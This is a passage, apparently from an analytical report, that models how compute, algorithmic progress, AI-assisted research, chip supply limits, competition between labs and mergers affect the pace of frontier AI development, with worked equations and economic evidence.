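Here k is a constant, λ (lambda) measures how much extra experimental compute helps, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is k × E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this rate, and past progress lowers it. The rate settles down when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when

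growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If λ/β were 0.8, ten doublings of experimental compute would produce eight doublings of algorithmic efficiency. By the paper's calculation, algorithmic efficiency moves halfway to this steady relationship within months because compute is growing so quickly.

Now let s be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%. If training and experimental compute keep the same shares of total research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and

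growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Everything before the last term is constant as long as s is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it was, since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving fivefold annual growth gives the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold growth.

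For example, a model with a time horizon of one hour is 7.4 doublings short of a working month, which is about 167 hours. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, a lab would reach a one-month horizon in about 52 months. If compute growth halved, each doubling would take 14 months, and the lab would need about 104 months.

This result depends heavily on the second equation. If algorithms instead improved by about 3.5 times a year, the paper's own estimate, regardless of how much compute the labs used for experiments, a compute slowdown would not affect their contribution. With training compute growing fivefold, that contribution would be about 44% of the growth in A × C. Halving compute growth would then lengthen the doubling time to less than ten months, and the model would reach a working month after about 72 months instead of 104. Both accounts are compatible with steady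 growth in compute and the time horizon, so we can't use that growth to decide between them.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers' labour as a second input to algorithmic progress. If growth in labour and compute slows together, the original result holds. If a lab loses compute growth but keeps expanding its research staff at the old rate, progress slows by less than half.

OpenAI's spending forecasts, as the press reported them in 2025, implied that compute would grow at about its earlier rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. When the model uses these forecasts, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the remaining progress falls in the period of slow growth. Investment plans have risen a good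 deal since 2025, so these dates are now less useful than the method used to calculate them.

### How well the model fits the evidence

Whitfill and colleagues test one part of the model, the claim that s is constant. The test requires AI models that share the same algorithms but differ in compute, so they use two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If s is constant, plotting the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

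A single slope approximately fit the 30 data points, explaining 90.6% of the variation within them over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 94.9%.

Most time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements for Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, since it covers only two model families and the flattening might be real. The test also provides no evidence about the second equation, because algorithms do not change within a family.

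*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's updated estimates, puts the doubling time for 2025 models at about three and a half months, half the earlier figure. Epoch AI likewise found that progress on three of its four measures of capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was an index based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Yet Epoch AI estimates that training compute is still growing at a steady fivefold a year, so something else must have changed, such as the methods or how much compute models use when they answer.

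A one-off improvement of this kind need not overturn the model's main result. At a doubling time of three and a half months, the AI system with a one-hour horizon reaches a horizon of one working month in 26 months, and halving compute growth still doubles that to 52. But a date predicted with the model would have been wrong by years.

### Algorithmic progress that depends on scale

Spending may also affect algorithmic progress more directly than by funding experiments. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They removed or replaced improvements in a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score.

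Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. They also overlapped. Combining them all gave a 7.9-fold improvement over an older design, well below the 21.7-fold improvement expected from multiplying the separate gains.

The missing gains seem to come from two changes whose value grows with compute. The larger was the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small training runs, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that needed more compute. The other change was the discovery, known as Chinchilla scaling, that developers should increase a model's training data as fast as its size. At 2023 levels of compute, the extrapolated gain is 352-fold from the Transformer and 3.7-fold from Chinchilla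 scaling. Together they account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

A lab in 2017 that knew about the Transformer but had little compute would have gained much less from it than a richer lab did. Some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress would not have appeared without higher spending on chips, even if researchers had come up with the same ideas at the same time. Treating compute and algorithms as separate causes therefore understates the effect of spending.

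The finding is a long extrapolation, though, from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the frontier models of 2023. The experiments also covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is later rewarded for good results on tasks, accounts for much of the more recent progress and may behave differently.

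### Is AI speeding up its own research?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute limits algorithmic progress and that more labour, human or artificial, would not speed it up. This was a reasonable simplification in 2025, but by late 2026 there was considerable evidence against the strict form of the assumption.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the most direct evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measurement was the growth rate of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had increased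 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

This is relevant to the time-horizon model because the index and the time horizon usually move together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that index scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons.

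*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. But other ways of analysing the benchmarks put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and the estimate fell to 1.4-fold when METR included models from other labs. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

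A simple calculation makes an effect of this size believable. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa supposed that coding had taken half of a researcher's time. Under a standard economic formula, the researcher's output would then rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, so it may overstate AI's effect.

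A 2.8-fold increase in research output need not speed up progress by 2.8 times, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses researcher Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, 2.8 times as much labour with the same compute would speed up progress by about 1.8 times.

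Tadepalli objects that a lab would not leave its compute unchanged. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, which gives the lab a strong reason to buy more chips. When labour and compute rise by the same proportion, the formula attributes 55% of the logarithmic gain to labour and 45% to compute. Applying that split to the 80% that METR credited to AI would leave about 44% for AI's direct help, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half. METR's finding about training compute does not settle the matter, because most research compute is used for other things.

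Another possibility is that Anthropic was late to an improvement that OpenAI had already made. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, so agents may not explain Anthropic's either. METR partly agrees, as it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. This explanation would look much weaker if Anthropic's pace rose a second time without a comparable new training method.

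### What OpenAI's pretraining data add

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, a word or part of a word, the evaluator takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(average of the logarithms of these probabilities)

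A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, so models from different years can be compared. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Each further reduction in loss normally takes more compute than the last, so such a sharp acceleration needs an explanation.

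AI-assisted research could explain the sudden drop. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee's view that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a large part of the acceleration in AI research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But the pseudonymous commenter gw offers a more ordinary explanation (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). OpenAI reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. Two years of delayed improvements, combined with compute that OpenAI had not yet used for pretraining, would produce a sudden drop even if AI had not contributed to the research. Gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

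The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer answers, so a model that predicts text better may gain less from working through a problem at length.

Capability can change without a matching change in loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. The sevenfold figure therefore can't be read as sevenfold faster AI development,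 and on its own it is weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

Given Anthropic's assessment as well, AI still seems more likely than not to be speeding up AI research. A strict version of the 2025 model, in which labour makes no difference, is probably wrong. The size of the effect is much less certain, and it could be well below a doubling after accounting for the contribution of extra research compute.

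### Could this continue without more chips?

If AI could keep improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips, investment would eventually matter much less to the pace of development. The notation of the time-horizon model helps show when this could happen. If AI systems do all the research, and better algorithms let the same chips do proportionally more of it, then research input is proportional to A and the growth rate of A is k × A^(λ−β). Each improvement makes the next come faster if λ is greater than β, but progress slows if λ is smaller, because ideas then get harder to find more quickly than the AI researchers improve.

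Forecasters often estimate the ratio λ/β by dividing past growth in algorithmic efficiency by past growth in research inputs. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that this could be misleading, because some of that efficiency growth depended on ever larger training runs. Labs with a fixed number of chips would not get that part of the growth.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small. In an invented example, a company trains its 2026 model on three times as much compute as its 2025 model. The old algorithms would have needed ten times as much to get the same result, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. If it had kept compute at the 2025 level, it might have measured a gain of 2.5-fold. The overstatement is modest because training compute grows only a little in one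 year, whereas it grows enormously over a decade. Davidson has to guess how companies measure progress, but they could settle the question by publishing how their new algorithms perform at the old scale.

Whitfill and Cunningham have since taken up the same question in a July 2026 note, listed in METR's *Notes*, on a new paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. For now, the feedback clearly needs chips. AI systems that do research run on the same hardware as experiments, so a lab that loses compute also loses some of its AI labour. In this respect, AI assistance makes progress more dependent on investment than when people did all the research.

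### Physical limits and higher prices

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Over a longer period, though, labs can't increase their compute faster than other companies can build and power the hardware.

At Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 years, a lab that decides in January 2027 that it needs another gigawatt-scale site would get it in early 2029. It would then need more time to train a model there. Extra money can shorten some of this work, but much of the wait depends little on the developer's budget. Before a utility connects a large data centre, it has to check that its network can carry the load and may have to build substations or transmission lines. Developers can install their own generators instead, but turbines and transformers also have long waiting lists.

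Memory and packaging limit the supply of AI chips. An AI processor sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep up with its calculations. A packaging plant mounts the processor and memory together on a base with very fine wiring. Only a few companies can make this memory or do this packaging at scale, and a new plant takes years to build and equip. When memory is short, making more processors doesn't help, because they can't train models without it.

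When supply can't grow, extra money raises prices. Suppose factories can deliver 100,000 chips this quarter and buyers have a total of $3 billion to spend. The chips will sell for about $30,000 each. If investors give the buyers another $1.5 billion, the price can rise to $45,000. A single lab with more money could outbid the others and train a bigger model, but the industry as a whole would get no more compute, and the extra $1.5 billion would go to suppliers and their shareholders.

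In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid extra to get compute quickly. It spent $5.0 billion on short-notice compute, about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter. If it hadn't paid the premium, some of those chips would presumably have gone to another customer.

Higher prices eventually increase supply because they make new factories and power stations more profitable. But suppliers have to believe that demand will last before they build, since a memory plant may open only after the boom that justified it has ended. The same money can therefore have little effect on total compute in one year and a large effect three years later.

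Better technology can ease these limits before new plants open. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing power it shipped doubled because the newer chips were faster, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. When companies need fewer chips to serve each customer, they have more left for research.

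Still, the labs' computing power can't keep growing at its recent rate for long unless the world's supply of chips grows faster. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, so its compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year. The computing power of chips sold worldwide grows only about 2.5-fold. If OpenAI started with about 12% of the world's AI compute, which is within Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, it would need all of the world's AI compute in less than four years.

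Eventually, the labs' compute can grow no faster than the world's supply of chips. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, if a lab's research compute slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold annual growth, its time horizon would grow at 57% of the earlier rate. A seven-month doubling time would become about twelve months, and going from a time horizon of one hour to one of a working month would take about 91 months instead of 52. AI assistance, which the model leaves out, could offset some of this slowdown.

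## When rivalry speeds up research and when it slows it

Two labs with the same money and chips may do different amounts of research because a discovery is worth more to one than to the other. The value of a discovery depends on what the lab already earns and how soon rivals could match the discovery. Economists have studied this in other industries since the 1940s and have found good reasons why competition could either speed up research or slow it down.

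### What a monopolist gains from a better product

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate because its new product replaces profits it already has. Suppose a company with no competitors earns $6 billion a year from its AI model and would earn $8 billion from a better one. Developing the better model would add $2 billion a year to its earnings, while an outsider that developed the same model and took over the whole market would gain $8 billion a year.

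Joseph Schumpeter stressed the opposite danger two decades earlier, as Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) recount in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. If rivals can match an invention at once and push its price down to cost, the inventor never recovers the money spent on research. He also thought large profits help firms pay for research. A study of American cartels supports this. Firms innovated more while fixing prices than after prosecutors stopped them, apparently because they had more money to spend. Frontier labs depend less on current profits because investors pay for much of their work, but those investors still expect large profits later.

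Richard Gilbert and David Newbery objected in 1982 that Arrow's argument assumes nobody else will make the discovery if the monopolist doesn't. Suppose an outsider is close to it, and that if the outsider succeeded, the two companies would share the market and earn $3 billion a year each. The outsider would gain $3 billion a year. The monopolist would earn $8 billion by getting there first but only $3 billion by coming second, so the research is now worth $5 billion a year to it instead of $2 billion. A monopolist that expects a challenger can therefore have more reason to do the research than the challenger has, though one that feels safe may do little.

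### Why level firms race and laggards give up

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines both forces in one model. Each industry in the model has two firms, which are either level or one step apart in technology. If the leader moves further ahead, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology, so the gap never exceeds one step and a leader gains nothing from more research.

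Firms with equally advanced technology do more research when competition is fierce. A price war leaves them with almost no profit, while a firm that gets one step ahead still earns the leader's full profit, so they have a strong incentive to pull ahead. Fierce competition discourages research by a firm that has fallen behind, because it earns nothing now and catching up would only bring it into a price war.

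Let π be the leader's profit, k the rate at which laggards copy for free, and c the strength of competition, from 0.5 (level firms collude fully) to 1 (they earn nothing). The research rates are then

level firm: n = √(k² + 2cπ) − k

laggard: m = √(k² + n² + 2π) − k − n

Stronger competition raises n, which lowers m. The table shows the result for the illustrative values π = 0.5 and k = 0.3.

| Competition | Research rate of each level firm | Research rate of a laggard | Share of time the firms are level | Steps forward a year, both firms |
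|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest (c = 0.5) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| Middling (c = 0.725) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| Fiercest (c = 1) | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

Firms that are level with each other do almost 60% more research under the fiercest competition than under the weakest. But one also gets ahead sooner, and laggards take longer to catch up, so the industry spends less time with firms level. As competition increases, total progress rises and then falls, forming a curve called the inverted U. With these numbers the curve is very shallow, and its peak is only about 2% above its lower end.

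Aghion and colleagues found a sharper curve in British data. They compared profit margins with patents in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited often. Patenting peaked where margins were about 5% of sales after the cost of capital. On their fitted curve, it was roughly a third lower at margins of 1% and 10%. Because successful innovation can itself change margins, they also looked at changes in competition that came from government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found a curve of the same shape.

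Results from other countries are mixed. One study found that American firms innovated less as competition increased, while another found that Spanish firms innovated more. Griffith and Van Reenen think the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that more competition has, on average, been associated with more innovation, although Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper.

Profit margins can't show where the frontier labs sit on this curve, because costs such as Anthropic's compute bought at short notice can turn a profit into a loss at any level of competition.

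### A patent race between two labs

The inverted U describes whole industries over many years. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) models a single race, in which each firm pays for research until one succeeds and only the winner gets the prize. A version of this model with invented numbers separates the effect of rivalry from the effect of having more labs.

Let h be a lab's hazard rate, the chance per year that it succeeds given that nobody has succeeded yet. A lab working alone at h = 0.25 would need four years on average. Running a lab at rate h costs h² a year, so doubling the chance of success costs four times as much. The prize is worth 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. If the rival succeeds at rate a, the race is worth

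W = (h − h²) / (h + a + 0.1)

to the lab. The top of the fraction is its expected gain per year minus its cost. The bottom is the rate at which the race ends plus the discount rate.

A lab that takes its rival's effort as given picks the h that makes W largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives the first-order condition

(1 − 2h)(h + a + 0.1) = h − h²

Dividing both sides by h + a + 0.1 gives 2h = 1 − W. The left side is the cost of slightly increasing the chance of success. The right side is the prize minus W, the value of still being in the race, which the lab gives up when it wins.

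For one lab, a is zero. For two equal rivals, a equals h once both have chosen. An owner of two labs instead maximises their combined value, (2h − 2h²) / (2h + 0.1).

| Case | First-order condition | h for each lab | Expected wait | Total spending a year | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | h² + 0.2h − 0.1 = 0 | 0.23 | 4.3 years | 0.054 | 0.54 |
| Two labs, one owner | h² + 0.1h − 0.05 = 0 | 0.18 | 2.8 years | 0.064 | 0.64 |
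| Two rivals | 3h² − 0.8h − 0.1 = 0 | 0.36 | 1.4 years | 0.258 | 0.56 |

The drop from 4.3 to 2.8 years comes from adding a second lab, not from rivalry. Costs rise with the square of effort, so two labs working moderately cost less than one working hard. Rivalry accounts for the further drop from 2.8 to 1.4 years. Winning ends the race, so an owner of both labs gives up a race worth 0.64 when either lab wins. A rival that wins gives up only its own position, worth 0.28, and ignores the equal loss it causes the other lab, so it works twice as hard as a lab under shared ownership.

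The rivals spend four times as much a year as the jointly owned pair. Their race lasts half as long, so they spend about twice as much in total to win the same prize. The extra spending is a waste from the labs' point of view, but customers get the invention sooner.

This result depends on how the labs pay for research. Lee and Wilde were responding to an earlier model by Glenn Loury, in which firms pay for everything in advance. In Loury's model, each firm invests less as the number of firms grows, because it is less likely to win and saves nothing if the race ends early. AI labs fall between the two models because they can cancel experiments but not their take-or-pay computing contracts.

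The example also assumes that extra money buys extra research. When chips are scarce, it buys less, so rivalry will shorten the wait by less. The example also leaves out a shared disaster that could end every firm's profits. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes one.

This model also leaves out past research. A lab's chance of success depends only on what it spends today, so nobody can get ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues let experience count in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, and rivalry can then collapse. In one of their examples, research would be profitable for one firm but not for two, and a firm gets better at it with time. Even a tiny head start is then enough to drive the follower out, although the follower's chance of winning is nearly as good. Both firms know that the leader will be first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile,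 and that the follower will have to quit then, so the follower is better off quitting at once.

The follower stays in the race if it has a real chance of taking the lead. This can happen when research has several stages and the follower might finish one first, or when the leader learns of its progress too late to respond. Frontier AI seems closer to this case. Labs keep much of their work secret until release, and a new training method can change which lab is ahead, as happened with reasoning models. Smaller developers that can't afford a comparable training run are more like the follower that drops out.

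### What copying does to the prize

A lab that comes second can often learn from the winner, unlike the loser in the worked example, who gets nothing. Researchers who change employers bring knowledge of which experiments failed, and a leak may reveal a design. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of the winner's model, a method called distillation. Even a rival that copies nothing can shrink the winner's prize by cutting prices.

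Suppose copying leaves the winner with 0.7 of the prize and gives the runner-up 0.3. The first-order condition becomes 2h = 0.7 − W, where W now includes the chance of collecting the runner-up's share. Each rival chooses h = 0.19, and the expected wait rises from 1.4 years to 2.6. A price war that halved the winner's prize and left the loser with nothing would have nearly the same effect.

If the two labs shared the prize equally, each would choose h = 0.1. The wait would be five years, longer than with a single lab, because each would prefer the other to pay for the discovery. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion with a model of frontier labs. If every lab published its findings immediately, rivals would slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, labs publish late and keep some of their research private.

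Distillation is probably far from perfect copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude. Taboga (2026), who recounts the accusation in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that it remains contested, and doubts that such data would be enough to reproduce a model's skill at long tasks. If an imitator departs from the original's behaviour with probability ε at each step, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

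1 − (1 − ε)^T

If an imitator has a 1% chance of departing from the original model's behavior at each step, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% for a ten-step task and 63% for a hundred-step task. After a departure, the imitator faces situations that its training examples don't cover. The original model learned to recover from its own errors by trial and reward, and training on its answers alone doesn't pass on that ability. Labs can also hide their models' reasoning and slow down accounts that seem to be harvesting outputs. An imitator can still get good scores on short tests, which are often what investors and customers see.

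When a lead is short, waiting also costs a lab revenue. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many labs. A frontier version's share of revenue halved within about 12 weeks of its launch period. They estimate by regression that the share fell by about 7% a week. At that rate, about a quarter of the version's cumulative share comes in its first four weeks.

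If a lab held back a finished model for four weeks, it would lose a quarter of the model's earnings, because its rivals would keep improving in the meantime. Without rivals, it would lose little more than four weeks' interest. The loss from delay is probably less than a quarter, since the market is growing quickly and OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than most. Still, a short lead gives a lab more reason to release a finished model quickly, even though it reduces the incentive to develop one.

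Developers may still have a reason to invest because the capability they build outlasts the models they sell. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model version loses about 96% of its value in a year, measured by its share of revenue, while the capability a developer carries into its next versions loses roughly 40% to 50%. If most research spending builds that longer-lasting capability, rivals destroy less of the value of that spending than the losses on individual models suggest. No developer discloses how it divides its spending between the two.

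### Evidence from processors, disk drives and imports

From 1993 to 2004, Intel and AMD sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, estimated a model of this market and then ran it without AMD. Intel alone would have improved its processors 4.2% faster. Performance was doubling about every seven quarters, so each doubling would have come three or four weeks sooner. But prices would have been 50% higher, and consumers would have been $12 billion a year worse off.

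Intel would have innovated slightly faster without AMD because processors are durable. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements, so Intel was competing with chips it had already sold. Without AMD, it could have charged more for each upgrade, which would have given it more reason to make upgrades attractive. If enough buyers had been new, Intel would have innovated more slowly without AMD.

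AI labs mostly charge by subscription or by use, so customers who refuse an upgrade don't own an older model they can keep using. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can keep running a copy. For closed models, the main reason for Intel's result is largely missing, so a merger of two AI labs may not speed up research in the same way.

The simulations are more useful for thinking about copying. Without any copying, the trailing firm fell too far behind and gave up. With a lot of copying, the leader had too little reason to innovate. In both cases a monopolist innovated faster than two rivals, but with moderate copying the two rivals were faster. Goettler and Gordon also found that innovation peaked when Intel shut AMD out of half the market, so rivalry sped up innovation up to a point in that market too.

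Evidence from other industries favours competition somewhat more. In the hard disk studies that Griffith and Van Reenen review, innovation increased when the industry went from one firm to two and from two to three, but showed no clear pattern beyond that. Established disk makers innovated less than new ones because new drives would have displaced their own products, as Arrow predicted. After a new competitor entered the car industry, existing firms innovated less, but the industry as a whole innovated more.

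Across many industries, European firms that faced more competition from Chinese imports took out more patents, while American firms that faced more took out fewer. The inverted U could explain the difference, since American markets were already more competitive and so may have been past the peak. But researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and an inverted U can fit almost any pattern if nobody measures in advance where the peak is.

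### What the AI data show

The leading labs are close in capability. Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models top the Epoch Capabilities Index together, and Zhang and colleagues find that rivals comparable to any leading model arrive almost continuously. Such labs should compete hard, by the reasoning of Aghion and colleagues. But a small gap is weak evidence of how fast the labs are progressing, because they would be just as close if they all progressed slowly or if followers copied quickly.

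Research effort is better evidence than the gap. Epoch AI estimates that both labs' compute spending is growing rapidly, as one would expect if they were trying to get ahead of each other. But their sales are also growing very quickly, which would lead even a lab without rivals to buy more chips.

On OpenRouter, newer model versions from other firms took about four fifths of the revenue share that a frontier version lost, or about two thirds under a narrower definition of the frontier. Competitive pressure differs by use. A version's share halved in nine weeks for programming and in seven months for role-play, but didn't decline for translation. A lab that stopped improving its models would soon lose its programming customers. This gives it a reason to do research, but the data don't establish how much extra research it does.

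Release dates are even weaker evidence. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days later, according to Taboga. Training and testing a frontier model takes longer than a few days, so the release of Kimi K3 can't have prompted the research behind Opus 5 and at most changed the date Opus 5 came out.

Rivalry may not even have brought release dates forward, because launches can fall close together by chance. If rivals launched 20 notable models a year on random dates, about a third of a lab's own releases would come within a week after one of them. Some observers suspect that labs hold back finished models until a competitor launches one, but Taboga found no public evidence of this. If they do, a rival's launch gives customers a better model sooner without speeding up the research behind it. Earlier release could still speed up later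 research a little, by bringing in revenue and records of how people use the model, though it also gives imitators an earlier start.

The price of a given level of model capability has fallen by about 70% a year, according to Zhang and colleagues. Labs seldom cut the list price of an existing model. Instead, new models offer more for the money. This makes technical progress a more likely cause than a simple price war, although list prices leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

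A 70% fall in price means that a dollar buys 3.3 times as much after a year. The 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar accounts for about a third of this on a logarithmic scale. Better methods and thinner profit margins presumably account for most of the rest. A monopolist's models would also become cheaper to run, but it would have less reason to pass the savings on. Lower prices don't necessarily mean faster innovation, since in Intel's case competition lowered prices a great deal but barely changed the pace of innovation.

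The change in investment after a sudden price cut is closer to a test of whether companies do less research when their leads shrink. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning, for less than a twentieth of the price of o1-preview. Nvidia's shares fell 17% as investors concluded that labs might need fewer chips. Yet Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the year to April 2026.

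The market was growing fast enough to make up for lost share. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the share of OpenRouter's traffic going to closed models from the four leading American labs fell from 64% to 23%, but use of those models grew nearly fortyfold. A lab can accept a short lead when its market is growing that fast. If growth slowed while copying stayed as quick, Schumpeter's worry would become much more serious.

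## What mergers, acquisitions and talent deals do to the pace

A company that can't match a rival's research can try to acquire the researchers, chips or customers it lacks. These deals take several legal forms, which affect who keeps working on which projects.

### Four kinds of deal

In a full acquisition, the buyer takes over the whole company. An acquihire is a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff. In a reverse acquihire, the buyer hires the staff and licenses the technology without buying the company. An investor can also take a minority stake in a lab and sell it computing capacity. A vertical merger joins companies at different stages of a supply chain, such as a chipmaker and a website where developers share models.

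| Deal | What the buyer gets | What happens to the other company | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full acquisition | Staff, products, technology and contracts | Becomes part of the buyer | SpaceX and Cursor |
| Reverse acquihire | Most of the key staff and a licence | Survives without them | Microsoft and Inflection |
| Minority stake with a compute contract | Shares and a large customer | Stays independent but needs the investor's chips | Amazon and Anthropic |
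| Vertical merger | A supplier, distributor or customer | Joins the buyer but still serves the buyer's rivals | Nvidia and Hugging Face |

Some deals combine buying a stake in a company with hiring from it. In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, and also hired its chief executive.

### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, according to The American Bazaar, and press reports said the deal valued the AI lab at $250 billion. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) reports that the lab had plenty of chips but few business customers, and that it went through several rounds of job cuts and restructuring. *Cursor and SpaceX* (2026), by kwokchain, describes the lab's research leadership as "entirely hollowed out" by April.

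Cursor, a coding tool from the San Francisco start-up Anysphere, had the opposite problem. It had many professional programmers as customers but depended on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell competing coding tools. It had begun training its own models, called Composer, starting from an open-weight model. When it announced a training partnership with SpaceX in April 2026, Cursor said it wanted to go much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute".

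The April agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, or to pay $10 billion for their work together, according to WTOP (2026). SpaceX used the option on June 16, days after its stock market listing, and paid entirely in shares (Kirkland & Ellis, *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). The purchase took effect on August 14. By the end of September, Cursor had brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). At that rate, its revenue would be about $4.6 billion a year, so SpaceX paid roughly 13 times annual sales.

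Cursor described the Grok 4.6 model, released around the time SpaceX's purchase of the company closed, as an early look at what the two companies could build together. On December 1, SpaceX renamed Cursor's tool Grok Build. SpaceX's own terminal-based coding tool now runs on Cursor's agent harness, the software that lets a model use files and other programs, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Maintaining one harness instead of two saves work but leaves one fewer team trying a different design.

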